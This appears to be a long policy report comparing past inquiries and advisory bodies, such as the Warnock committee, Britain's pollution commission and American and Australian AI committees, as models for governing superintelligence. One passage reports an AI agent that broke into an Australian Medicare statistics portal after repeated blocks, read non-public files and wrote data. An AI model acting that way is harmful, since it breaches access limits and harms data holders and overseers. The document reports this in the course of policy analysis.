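Parliament came close to banning the research. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist, that would have stopped scientists from experimenting on IVF embryos. Hammond-Browning takes the vote as a sign that much of society, or at least its representatives, found the committee's recommendations abhorrent. Powell's opponents used up the time set aside for private members' bills, so his bill never became law.

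The same year, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. Mary Donaldson, a former Lord Mayor of London, chaired it, and its members included other lay people as well as scientists and doctors. It visited clinics, approved research projects and applied the 14-day limit. It could not punish anyone, but a researcher who ignored it risked losing grants and the respect of colleagues. When MPs returned to the subject, they could therefore examine several years of licensing.

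They did so in April 1990, when the government's own bill offered them a choice between a ban and research under licence. The parties let their members vote as they wished. The House of Commons chose research by 364 votes to 193, after the House of Lords had done the same by 234 to 80. Hammond-Browning attributes the change since 1985 to the scientists, who presented a united front while their religious opponents became more divided. The scientists also had a well-timed success a few days before the Commons vote, when a team in London reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos to avoid an inherited disease. The Warnock committee had thought such testing unlikely to be feasible "for some considerable time".

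The change was probably less dramatic than it looks. Fewer than half of all MPs voted on Powell's bill, which came up on a Friday, when many are away in their constituencies. Between the two votes, the number against research fell by only 45, while the number in favour rose by almost 300. There had been a general election, and some MPs certainly changed their minds, but much of the new support probably came from people who had not voted in 1985. Powell may even have helped the researchers, because the threat of a ban gave them a strong reason to organise and to accept licensing.

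The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to keep an embryo in the laboratory after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects clinics and research projects. Its chair cannot be a doctor or an embryologist, much as the committee had recommended.

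### Whether to extend the limit

For about 25 years the limit stopped almost nobody, because scientists could not keep embryos alive that long. Then, in 2016, two teams, one American and one British, grew human embryos up to the limit and ended the experiments there, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*.

Many researchers now want the limit extended from 14 days to 28, and the HFEA recommended this in 2024. The main organs begin to form in the third and fourth weeks, and some miscarriages and birth defects may start then too. From about the end of the fourth week, scientists can study tissue that women donate after an abortion, so the gap in their knowledge is mainly between day 14 and day 28. Opponents reply that a limit does little to restrain research if it is extended as soon as scientists reach it.

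Moral theory does not settle whether the limit should be 14 or 28 days. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes a popular view that an embryo gains moral status gradually as it develops. Someone who holds this view could accept 28 days or insist on 14, because it doesn't specify how much status an embryo has on any particular day. In the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*, part of a review of the limit, members of the public have considered different ways to govern embryo research.

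The three members who opposed all experiments predicted in 1984 that limits on the time and type of research would erode. They have been partly right about the type. Parliament allowed research for more purposes in 2001 and permitted embryos that mix human and animal material in 2008. It has not changed the time limit in 36 years, although scientists have been able to grow embryos to that limit for only the last ten.

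The rest of the Act has aged less well. In June 2026 Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, led a Lords debate on whether the law was still adequate. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* reports that clinics sell patients expensive extra treatments with little evidence that they work, and that the regulator has few powers to intervene. In 2015 Hammond-Browning had already called for a new committee like Warnock's to consider artificial wombs and other techniques that the first could not examine properly.

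### The claims made in the Lords

IVF was already possible when ministers appointed the Warnock committee. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was four years old, and by the time the committee reported there had been hundreds of IVF births worldwide. Lord Hunt was therefore wrong to tell the Lords on 29 January 2026 that the committee had helped set a global standard for IVF "long before the scientific developments made it possible". Baroness Harding was more careful in Parliament three days earlier, when she said that the committee began work long before many of the developments were really possible. That is true of embryo testing, for example.

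Hunt also credited Harding with the point that embryos could survive for only two days when Warnock proposed a 14-day limit. But Edwards, Steptoe and their colleague Jean Purdy had reported in 1971 that they had grown human embryos to the blastocyst stage, which takes five or six days. The two-day figure may come from the clinics, which usually moved embryos to the womb after two or three days. The peers were still right in their main point that the committee set its limit well beyond what scientists could then do, since even a week is only half of 14 days.

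The committee also did not need an accurate forecast to propose its limit. It considered whether scientists might one day grow a child entirely outside the womb, and decided that this was too far ahead to predict. But it pointed out that a 14-day limit would prohibit it anyway. The best lesson here for people who want a limit on superintelligence is that they would not have to prove when it will arrive.

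The history gives less support to acting before a technology exists. Britain began its inquiry once people could see that IVF worked, and the committee warned against legislating too fast without a public consensus. By that standard, the right time for an AI inquiry would be about now, when companies use AI to do some of their research but nobody has built a superintelligence.

### How well the analogy fits superintelligence

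In *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, Cave regards the Warnock report as a model for regulating other ethically charged areas of science. But AI only partly meets the conditions under which that model worked.

Superintelligence has no agreed measure, so supporters of a legal limit would need to base it on a specific capability, such as the self-copying that AISI already tests for. This would be harder to enforce than the 14-day limit on embryo research, because embryologists know an embryo's age and can stop in time. Testers may fail to discover everything a model can do, and a developer may find out that a model has crossed the threshold only after training it.

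The embryo debate suggests two remedies. The 1990 Act relies on both a biological marker and a count of days, and an AI law could likewise combine two limits. Developers would have to stop when a model passed the capability test or when its training had used a fixed amount of computing power, whichever came first. Those who wanted to set the embryo limit at the point when an embryo might first feel pain suggested subtracting a few days, in case they had the date wrong. A government could similarly set its threshold well below the level it considers dangerous.

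Any such threshold would need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same computing power. Even the 14-day rule had problems with its definitions. The 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and in 2001 a judge ruled that it did not cover embryos made by cloning, which involves no fertilisation. Parliament hurriedly banned reproductive cloning, and higher courts later reversed the ruling. Scientists can now also use stem cells to make structures that closely resemble embryos, and the 14-day limit does not apply to them.

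More encouragingly, only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a licensing authority might have fewer premises to inspect than the HFEA does. Embryo research in the 1980s also took place in a small number of clinics and laboratories, but the doctors involved already answered to a professional body that could end their careers, and AI engineers have no such body. The weak point is that nobody can recall a model once a company has published it for anyone to download.

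The Warnock committee made its recommendations for the United Kingdom and thought that an international approach should wait until individual countries had formed their own views. Viscount Camrose argued in January that this would not work for superintelligence, because companies can do the research almost anywhere and regulation would have to be global. Supporters can answer that Britain could still ban the sale of models whose training broke the limit. They can also point out that other countries, including China in its 2003 guidelines, copied the 14-day rule without a treaty.

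But other governments could adopt the 14-day rule while giving up almost nothing, because no scientist was yet able to break it. An AI limit would be as easy to adopt only if governments set it far above what today's models can do, and the leading companies are spending enormous sums to reach that level soon. The limit might start to restrict their work within a year or two, rather than after a quarter of a century as the 14-day rule did.

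Embryos also have no obvious military use, so no government worried that a rival would gain a military advantage by growing them for longer. Hunt himself told the Lords that the major military powers have a strong motive to use AI to gain a decisive advantage. Lord Markham pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread even though building them takes enriched uranium and large plants that other countries can observe, and he expected superintelligence to be much easier to hide. He probably exaggerates how easy it would be to hide at present, because training a leading model takes a huge data centre and many thousands of specialised chips.

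Supporters reply by citing treaties. Hunt mentioned the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Lord Clement-Jones mentioned the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. According to Hansard, Clement-Jones claimed that every country signed the protocol within two years, but it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. The chemical weapons treaty is the better precedent because it bans weapons that armies wanted and allows inspections, though it does not show that a country would give up a weapon it expected to be decisive.

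Embryo research and AI differ most in the kind of harm at issue. People who believe embryos deserve protection think it is wrong to keep one alive too long and experiment on it, whatever the result. The Warnock committee could therefore choose a limit without estimating the chance of a disaster. The closest equivalent for AI is whether a conscious machine would deserve rights, which a columnist raises in The Spectator Australia's *Can superintelligent AI be regulated?* (2026). But the peers who want a limit on AI are mainly worried about danger to people. How strict that limit should be depends partly on how likely the danger is, so an AI committee could not avoid forecasts as completely as Warnock's did.

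If a researcher broke the 14-day limit, the harm would also be confined to the embryos in that laboratory and a court could deal with it afterwards, whereas a prosecution would come far too late if a company trained a system that escaped its control. Supporters of a limit on AI can reasonably reply that this calls for stricter enforcement, not for having no limit. The Warnock committee wanted researchers to apply before each project, name the person responsible, and explain why they could not get the same results without using human embryos. An AI regulator could similarly ask a company to explain, before a large training run, why a system that is superhuman at only one task would not be enough. The regulator would also need inspectors in the laboratory during the training, with the power to stop it.

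## From report to law: how much is adopted, and how fast

The Warnock committee took two years to write its report, and Parliament took another six to pass a law based on it. Many inquiries never lead to a law. A report has no legal force, so it changes nothing until ministers, drafters, legislators and finance officials act on it, and most of them had no part in writing it.

### What happens after publication

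In Britain, one department normally prepares the government response after consulting any others the recommendations would affect. Accepting a recommendation commits ministers politically but not legally. If the recommendation requires a new law, officials write instructions for the government's specialist drafters, and the minister competes with colleagues for a place in the year's programme of bills. Parliament may amend the bill, and the act may leave important details to regulations that ministers write later.

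A proposal that becomes law may still need funding. The US Congress authorises spending and provides the money in separate decisions. In January 2021, for example, it authorised subsidies for computer chip factories, but it did not fund them until August 2022.

British governments have rarely had to account for what they did after an inquiry reported. The Institute for Government's 2017 review, *How public inquiries can lead to change*, covered 68 inquiries launched since 1990. Select committees had fully followed up only six of them. Departments may have carried out many recommendations that no committee checked, but Parliament had no reliable way of knowing.

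Part of the problem is that a statutory inquiry legally ends once the chair has delivered the report and told the minister that the work is complete. After that, nobody from the inquiry has the authority to ask what has been done about its recommendations. Sir Brian Langstaff, who investigated how the health service gave patients infected blood, got round this by keeping his inquiry open after he reported in May 2024. He held more hearings a year later and published a further report on the compensation scheme.

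As a more general solution, the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee proposed in *Public inquiries: Enhancing public trust* (2024) that a joint committee of both Houses monitor what governments do with recommendations. This would suit an inquiry into AI particularly well, because the joint committee could ask whether a recommendation still made sense as well as whether the department had carried it out. In 2025 the government agreed to publish a record of inquiry recommendations made since 2024. That will help, but departments will be reporting on their own progress.

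### When commissions have influence

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama examines what makes a commission influential. He used interviews, case studies, and data on whether the government adopted the main proposals of roughly 50 American national security commissions from the early 1980s onward. Commissions that followed a crisis had more influence than the rest. Tama argues that a crisis makes politicians want to act while they still disagree about what to do, and that a plan gains credibility when a bipartisan panel supports it, though the panel has to report before interest fades.

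The Hart–Rudman commission illustrates his argument. Early in 2001 it warned of attacks on American soil and proposed a new homeland security agency, but Congress did not create one. The September 11 attacks changed the politics. Much the same proposal then quickly gained support, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002.

The 9/11 Commission probably made a difference, though it is hard to rule out that the crisis would have produced the reform without it. Earlier panels had suggested a stronger head for the intelligence agencies, but Congress had not created one. Within five months of the commission's report, after victims' families campaigned for its plan, Congress had created a director of national intelligence.

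Tama's finding is discouraging for anyone who wants a government to act on superintelligence before something goes wrong. The commissions he studied, like Baird's examples, mostly dealt with the government's own agencies, so one that asks ministers to restrain private companies might need an even bigger crisis to get its proposals adopted.

### Why the share of recommendations adopted misleads

Counting how many of an inquiry's recommendations the government adopted is the simplest way to judge it, but the count can mislead because some recommendations matter more than others. Suppose a commission on AI makes 20 recommendations, of which 18 ask departments to publish guidance and two ask for a licensing law and a regulator. If the government only publishes the guidance, it has adopted 90% of the recommendations without carrying out the report's main proposals.

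Governments would also have carried out some recommendations anyway. Inquiry members talk to officials, hear what they are planning, and may recommend it. A cautious commission can raise its adoption rate by proposing only what ministers already want, so a high rate can be a sign of weakness. The best evidence of influence is a recommendation that ministers opposed before the report and carried out afterwards, or a bill whose text changed after the report.

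The word "adopted" is also ambiguous. It might mean that a minister accepted the idea, that Congress ordered a study, or that a new service is running. People also repeat the totals without checking them. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter article drawing on a report in Wired, said that more than 190 laws in 2021 alone included recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI. Congress passed fewer than 190 laws on all subjects that year, so the figure may count proposals or separate provisions.

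### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created this commission in the defence act of August 2018. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), its subjects included the risks of military AI and what they meant for international law, the ethics of using AI in defence, and ways to encourage the sharing of AI training data. Administration officials and the leaders of congressional committees appointed its members, of whom there could be up to 15.

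NSCAI's members began making recommendations well before they finished their work. In March 2020, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) covered six subjects, from research funding to cooperation with allies, and included a table of costs and an appendix of draft legislation that congressional staff could put into a bill. Later that year the members unanimously approved another 35 recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*.

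Some of the commission's ideas became law before its final report came out. The defence act that Congress passed on 1 January 2021 allowed the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on emerging technology. The act also created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers access to computers and data that only large companies could otherwise afford.

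The commission published its final report two months later and spent its last months promoting it. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, told Defense Daily that he hoped some of the "low-hanging fruit" would be carried out in about six months, and that the "big moves" would depend on the White House and Congress. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* describes how Congress required the defence secretary to brief the defence committees at least once a year on progress with the recommendations, including the funding for each activity.

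Most of the commission's biggest proposals were not adopted. It wanted a White House technology council led by the vice president and a new academy to train digital experts for the civil service, and Congress created neither. It also wanted the government to double spending on non-military AI research every year until the total reached $32 billion in 2026, but actual spending stayed far below that. The main exception was the subsidies for chip factories, but many others were also asking for those, including the chip companies.

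A count of the commission's successes can be misleading. In January 2021, such a count could have included the research resource, although Congress had only ordered a plan for the resource. The task force did not deliver that plan until January 2023, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later.

Although the commission had a good record of getting its ideas into law, it gave Congress no plan for machines that could do most human work. It concentrated on technology that the armed forces could use fairly soon and said little about general AI, which it treated mainly as a goal for long-term research. Congress returned to the subject in December 2025, when the defence act for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that senior officials will use this committee to write the department's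 policy on advanced AI, including systems that approach or reach general intelligence.

### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

The same 2018 defence act created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to recommend a strategy against cyberattacks. Unlike the AI commission, it included four sitting legislators. Its chairs were Senator Angus King, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican. Both sat on the committees that write the annual defence bill, so they could argue for their own recommendations while colleagues decided what to include.

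The Solarium commission made 82 recommendations in March 2020 and followed them with draft legislation. Less than ten months later, the defence act of January 2021 put about 25 of the recommendations into law. The most important created a national cyber director in the White House. The Trump administration had not wanted the post, so its creation is better evidence of the commission's influence than the number of recommendations adopted.

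After the commission closed, its leaders kept tracking its recommendations through a non-profit project called CSC 2.0. By 2024 the project judged that the government had carried out, or nearly carried out, about 80% of the original list. In 2025 it checked again and reported that almost a quarter of the recommendations it had counted as complete no longer were, after cuts to cyber agencies and programmes. The leaders had a reason to grade their own work generously, so their willingness to report this setback makes the earlier figures more believable.

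Having legislators as members probably helped, though a comparison of two commissions can't prove it. Much of the Solarium report dealt with how government agencies should defend networks, a subject that fits easily into a defence bill. The commission that Warner and Rounds propose would have some of the same advantage.

Both commissions also benefited from the defence bill, one of the few bills that Congress passes every year. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had happened through it. The act passed in December 2025 ran to 1,259 pages, so a modest provision could get through without a debate of its own. That is less likely for a rule that would stop a company from releasing its newest model. Britain has no close equivalent, and a British committee that drafted its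 own legislation would still need a minister to find time for it.

### Australia's Senate committee on AI

Australia's federal parliament has investigated AI twice in three years, with very different results. The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024, and the committee published its final report that November. ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft* lists the committee's 13 recommendations. The first was to pass a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The committee wanted the law to classify general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, as high-risk.

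The Senate asks governments to reply to its committees within three months. In this case the Australian Government (2026) took more than sixteen months, replying on 1 April after the industry department had consulted 21 other departments and agencies. It said existing laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI, and that the country's new AI Safety Institute would test models but would not be a regulator.

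In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Hunter Jay, who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, complained that the government was ignoring physical dangers from AI and moving far too slowly to keep up with the technology. He was right about the pace, because a reply to evidence from 2024 was already out of date in 2026. While the committee waited, the government published a national AI plan and funded the institute, but neither was the law that the committee had asked for.

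### The Joint Select Committee and the frontier AI standards

The second inquiry moved much faster. Parliament created the Joint Select Committee on AI on 20 August 2026 and required a final report by 30 November. Submissions closed on 14 September. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, and its deputy chair, the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, sent early advice to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in a letter dated 12 October.

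An Australian committee recommended independent safety audits of the leading AI companies, with access to their systems, and clear deadlines for reporting incidents. It also recommended that the country's electronic intelligence agency get early access to new models from companies that train frontier AI in Australia (UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*).

On 10 November the government announced that it would make safety and security standards compulsory for frontier AI companies. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the companies would have to:

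- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated rules as the technology changes

Each of these duties matches a recommendation in the letter, and the government said its plan aligned with the committee's advice. The government had taken 29 days, and on the face of it, few inquiries have had such a quick effect.

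But the government had other reasons to act. In July, before the committee existed, ministers had announced national AI standards and said they expected to legislate early in 2027 (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*). The announcement dealt mostly with electricity and water for data centres and protection for artists' work, and did not mention independent evaluation or incident reports. But by the time of the October letter, the government was already planning to include frontier models in the legislation, according to UA.News, relaying an ABC News report.

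Ministers had also learned that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal that held statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked the agent several times before it got in, read non-public files and wrote data to the server. OpenAI told the Australian authorities only in September, by email to a public mailbox (cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*). The government ordered a rapid review, and Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations on the day he announced the standards (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presents the new duties as the government's response to the break-in and does not mention the committee.

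It is also unclear who was advising whom. David Pocock, an independent senator, complained that the prime minister's office had marked up the letter before the committee sent it. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that a senior adviser made several suggestions and wrote "fine" beside some passages. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently. Duniam belongs to the opposition and had little reason to do Albanese a favour. A committee that wants quick action may also sensibly ask what the government can do. Still, if the prime minister's office had already approved parts of the letter, a close match between the letter and the announcement is weak evidence that the committee persuaded anyone.

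The committee's best claim to credit is for independent evaluation. The break-in is enough to explain why ministers wanted companies to report incidents, and the rapid review also asked them to consider this. The break-in is a less direct reason for outsiders to examine models before anything has gone wrong. But Dario Amodei had already called for independent evaluators inside laboratories a month before the letter.

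The final report came out about three weeks after the announcement and made 46 recommendations. The committee proposed evaluators inside the laboratories and a standing parliamentary committee on AI. It also wanted to stop regulators from penalising a company based on its mandatory disclosures about possible unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently (Piper Alderman). The November announcement included none of these details. If they appear in the bill, that will be much stronger evidence of the committee's influence than the 29 days.

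Other recommendations will be almost impossible to score. The committee asked the government to consider ways of sharing the economic gains from AI companies and data centres with the wider community, so ministers could truthfully report that they had carried this out after only a brief discussion. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* welcomed the recommendation but objected that it included no concrete measure. The Academy had suggested a levy of 2.5% on the companies' revenue.

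None of this has changed the law on frontier AI. The government has not published a draft bill, defined a frontier company or said when the duties would begin. Parliament did pass a Digital Duty of Care Act in late November, which sets minimum safety standards for online services, including AI chatbots (WSOC-TV's *Australia passes online safety law*). But the government had promised that law before the joint committee existed, and the opposition leader has vowed to repeal it. A frontier AI law is more likely to survive a change of government if both main parties support it, which suggests one advantage of a committee with members from both.

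### How long the main bodies took

The times in the table run from the appointment of each body, or from the statute that created it. The law in the last column dealt with the same subject as the report, but the report did not necessarily cause it.

| Body | Appointment to report | Report to law | The law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnock committee, UK | 2 years | 6 years 4 months | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 |
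| Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies, Canada | 4 years 1 month | 10 years 4 months | Assisted Human Reproduction Act 2004 |
| Royal Commission on Genetic Modification, New Zealand | 14 months | 2 years 3 months | Rules of October 2003 allowing releases under conditions |
| 9/11 Commission, US | 20 months | 5 months | Intelligence reform act of December 2004 |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission, US | 19 months | Under 10 months | Defence act of January 2021 |
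| National Security Commission on AI, US | About 2½ years | First provisions passed 2 months before the final report | Defence act of January 2021 |
| High-Level Expert Group on AI, EU | 10 months to its ethics guidelines | 5 years 2 months | AI Act of 2024 |
| Automated Decision Systems Task Force, New York | 18 months | Just over 2 years | Annual reporting law of 2022 |
| Senate AI committee, Australia | 8 months | No dedicated law after 2 years | None |
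| Joint Select Committee on AI, Australia | Just over 3 months | Bill expected in early 2027 | None yet |
| Royal commission on AI, South Australia | Due after 9 months | Not yet reported | None yet |
| Super Intelligence Force, US | Due after 120 days | Not yet reported | None yet |

In Britain, Canada, New Zealand, New York and the European Union, the wait for legislation after the report was longer than the inquiry. If Warnock's committee had finished in half the time, Parliament might still not have legislated until 1990. For the three American commissions, the wait was shorter than the inquiry. One followed a major attack, and the other two could use the defence bill to get their proposals enacted.

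Canada had the longest wait. In 1995, almost two years after its royal commission reported, the government asked doctors and researchers to stop several practices voluntarily. It introduced a bill the following year, but the bill lapsed when the prime minister called an election. Parliament passed an act in 2004, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down much of it for intruding on the powers of the provinces. The law was still unsettled 23 years after the 1987 campaign for an inquiry.

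### Whether inquiries delay action

Ministers are often accused of appointing inquiries to avoid making decisions, and some research supports this. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), by the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, studied when British governments appointed inquiries between 1984 and 2003, and found that the choice depended heavily on short-term efforts to avoid blame. While an inquiry is sitting, a minister can answer awkward questions by saying that it would be wrong to anticipate the findings.

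An inquiry set up for bad reasons can still be useful. Once a government has appointed independent members, it can't easily control what they find, and critics can use the report to make specific demands. The Bush administration at first opposed creating the 9/11 Commission but later signed its main proposal into law.

Inquiries can also give advice before they finish. After 97 Liverpool supporters were fatally injured in a crush at the Hillsborough football ground in April 1989, Lord Justice Taylor published an interim report that August with 43 recommendations, many of which clubs could carry out for the new season. He finished his longer-term advice on stadium design in January 1990. The National Security Commission on AI also made early recommendations that could be acted on before it finished its work.

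Early advice also carries risks. A petition hosted by GetUp, an Australian campaign group, complained that the joint committee had allowed only 16 working days for submissions on 14 terms of reference. The petitioner suspected that the two main parties had already decided the findings. The petition offers no proof of that, but anyone who needed a month to analyse the subject properly could not have contributed much. A quick interim report also tends to collect the easy proposals. Ministers can carry those out, claim that they have acted, and delay the harder ones until public interest has faded.

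An inquiry into superintelligence could avoid some of this by choosing its early subjects carefully. Members could find out within three months which minister has the power to act if a model fails a safety test, and could draft a duty to report incidents at the same time. Neither task depends on a forecast, and both would matter if the next serious incident happened before the final report. Members would need longer to decide which test results should stop development, but they should publish a provisional answer while ministers are still under pressure to act, even if some members expect to revise it.

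The government can reduce the delay as well. It could promise, as South Australia has, to continue other AI policy work in the meantime. It could also commit in the terms of reference to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, name the official responsible for carrying out the ones it accepts, and give reasons for rejecting the rest. Under the 60-day limit in the Warner and Rounds bill, Australia's Senate committee would have received its answer by the end of January 2025 rather than in April 2026.

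## Permanent advisory bodies and why governments close them

Members of a permanent advisory body can return to a subject each time the technology changes, ask ministers what became of earlier advice, and examine questions that ministers would rather avoid.

Geoff Mulgan, then head of the innovation charity Nesta, proposed a permanent advisory body for AI in 2016. He complained that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done", as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported that year. Nesta wanted a Machine Intelligence Commission with powers similar to those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which the government had abolished five years earlier.

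### The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution

Harold Wilson's government created the commission in 1970 to advise on pollution, on whether there was enough research, and on "the future possibilities of danger to the environment". It had no deadline and was not limited to a single question. Lawton, Owens and Eddy (2006), in *The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution*, explain that its 14 members worked part time and came from the biological, physical and social sciences, some with experience of industry or farming. They served as individuals, usually for about six years. People called the commission a "committee of experts" rather than an "expert committee", because no single discipline dominated and a chemist might have to convince an economist.

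The members normally chose their own subjects. Ministers chose the subject only three times in the first 36 years, most recently when they asked about people who live beside fields sprayed with pesticides.

The members came to study lead in petrol through a consultation. In 1981 they decided to review the whole field of pollution and invited organisations and individuals to say which kinds worried them most. The replies showed so much concern about lead that the members finished that part first and published it separately, on 18 April 1983.

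The members could not show that the usual amount of lead in British people's blood was harmful, so they based their argument on the margin of safety. Signs of poisoning occasionally appeared at about 50 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood, and the average was about a quarter of that. The members knew of no other poison that was so widespread and also present in people at even a tenth of the level that could cause symptoms. They thought it prudent to widen the margin, and recommended that all new cars should soon have to run on unleaded petrol. An AI commission could argue in a similar way about how close current models are to a dangerous capability, although nobody has established what level of capability is dangerous.

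Hansard (1983) records that Tom King, the environment secretary, accepted the recommendation in the House of Commons that afternoon. A newspaper report, *Britain bans petrol lead to protect children, but N.Z. not following suit*, says he accepted it less than an hour after it was made. Two years earlier, King had chosen only to reduce the lead in petrol, from 0.4 to 0.15 grams per litre by the end of 1985, so the Labour spokesman, Gerald Kaufman, called the announcement a U-turn.

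The commission was only partly responsible for the change. Labour had wanted lead-free petrol for two years, a campaign group called CLEAR had been pressing for it, and a general election was less than two months away. King told MPs that attitudes had changed markedly, partly because people no longer expected refineries to need such heavy investment. But a minister who had defended a different policy needed a respectable reason to change his mind, and the commission, which was independent of both the campaigners and the oil industry, gave him one.

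European law stopped any member state from demanding less than 0.15 grams of lead per litre of petrol, so Britain first had to persuade its neighbours. In 1985 European governments agreed that every member state would have to make unleaded petrol available by October 1989. British petrol stations sold leaded petrol until 2000, 17 years after the report, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. But the commission had asked only for new cars to use unleaded petrol by 1990 at the latest, and many older cars still needed leaded petrol.

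Some of the commission's other advice took much longer to have an effect. In 1976 the members proposed a single system to control pollution of air, water and land. Lawton and colleagues write that this was too radical for the government of the day, but Parliament adopted a version in 1990. The members also argued in 1976 against any major expansion of nuclear power until somebody had shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that there was a safe way to deal with highly radioactive waste. A rule for AI could copy this test, since it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. The advice did not bind ministers, who approved two more nuclear power stations in 1978.

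In 1994 the members criticised the practice of predicting traffic growth and then building roads to carry it. A different government moved away from the practice in 1998, after years of protests against new roads, but by 2006 no government had replied to the report, one of only two left unanswered.

Susan Owens, a geographer, studied the commission's influence using interviews, archives and her observations as a member from 1998 to 2008. She argues that influence is a spectrum of effects, according to the University of Oxford's *Expert advice and environmental policy*. The petrol decision would be near one end, and a slow change in how officials think about a problem near the other. In a 2012 article, whose abstract appears in *Experts and environmental law* (2013), she attributes the commission's success especially to its mix of experts, its autonomy, its contacts and its long life. At a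 later symposium, she also stressed how members from different disciplines reasoned together, according to O'Hare (2016) in *Knowledge Expertise and the Policy Process*.

The body's long life gave its members a second chance to make their case. Fisher notes in *The Enigma of Expertise* that they recommended an integrated approach to environmental problems in 1976 and again in 2002. But the longer the gap between a report and a law, the harder it is to know whether one led to the other. By 1990 campaigners and European governments also wanted tighter control of pollution. Owens was also judging a body she had helped to run, although Fisher finds her conclusions cautious.

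### How the commission ended

In 2007 independent consultants concluded that the commission's work was still needed. The environment department agreed, calling the reports "highly influential" and promising a stable budget, starting at about £1 million a year (Defra, 2008).

Two years later a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office and announced that it would abolish the commission. Caroline Spelman, the new environment secretary, said in a statement (Defra, 2010) that few organisations could advise on the environment in 1970, but that the government now had many independent sources of advice. She named the Royal Society, the research councils and Foresight, the government's own programme for studying the future. In a Defra press release the same day, she said that the government's priority was to reduce the deficit and that much of what such bodies did was "now everyday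 Government business".

She was right that the government had many more advisers than in 1970. But Foresight was part of the government, and neither the Royal Society nor the research councils had a standing duty to look for environmental dangers that ministers were neglecting. Defra's chief scientist, Robert Watson, made a better argument at a farewell seminar. According to Clover's *Burning this quango is an eco disaster*, he said the commission had performed superbly but that advice had become more international. Advice on AI has also become more international, with an international safety report and a UN panel, but their experts do not recommend particular laws to the British government.

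The Sustainable Development Commission lost its Defra funding at the same time. A new government looking for savings is a more convincing explanation for both closures than the one some critics suspected, that ministers wanted less scrutiny. Stuart Parkinson made this complaint in Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Scientists condemn government over cuts to environmental watchdogs* (2010). The best evidence for it is in The Ecologist's *Jonathon Porritt slams Government decision to scrap crucial watchdog*, which says the Treasury had reportedly told the Commission that its 2009 report on economic growth "wasn't the kind of advice the UK Government needed". But Labour was in power when the Treasury said this, and Labour kept the Commission going.

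The royal commission was also easy to close because it depended on a royal warrant. It shut in the spring of 2011, before Parliament had passed the act that ministers used to abolish public bodies set up by statute.

### Two commissions on genetics and biotechnology

Labour created two permanent bodies at the turn of the century, when many people distrusted how the government regulated genetic science. One was the Human Genetics Commission, chaired by the barrister Helena Kennedy. Progress Educational Trust's *New Human Genetics Commission* describes its members as leading clinicians, researchers, ethicists, lawyers and lay people. They were to advise ministers and promote public debate about the practical and ethical effects of human genetics.

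The clearest success of the UK's Human Genetics Commission was a law making it a crime to secretly test another person's DNA, which it recommended in 2002 and Parliament passed in 2004. Because the commission was permanent, it could also return to a subject. In 2003 it reported on genetic tests sold directly to the public. It looked at them again in 2007, as more companies began selling them, and published principles for the industry in 2010.

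That year the commission appeared on a leaked list of 177 public bodies facing review and possible abolition, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Jonathan Montgomery, then its chair, told members that the decision to replace it reflected "the need to reduce costs" rather than a change in the government's attitude to genetics, in a letter quoted on Powerbase's wiki page *Human Genetics Commission*. In 2012 a committee of experts inside the health department took over, with a wider remit. Writing in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Government needs proper advisory committee to make ethical decisions in genetics policy* (2015), a former lay member regretted the change because the old commission had listened to people affected directly or indirectly by genetics.

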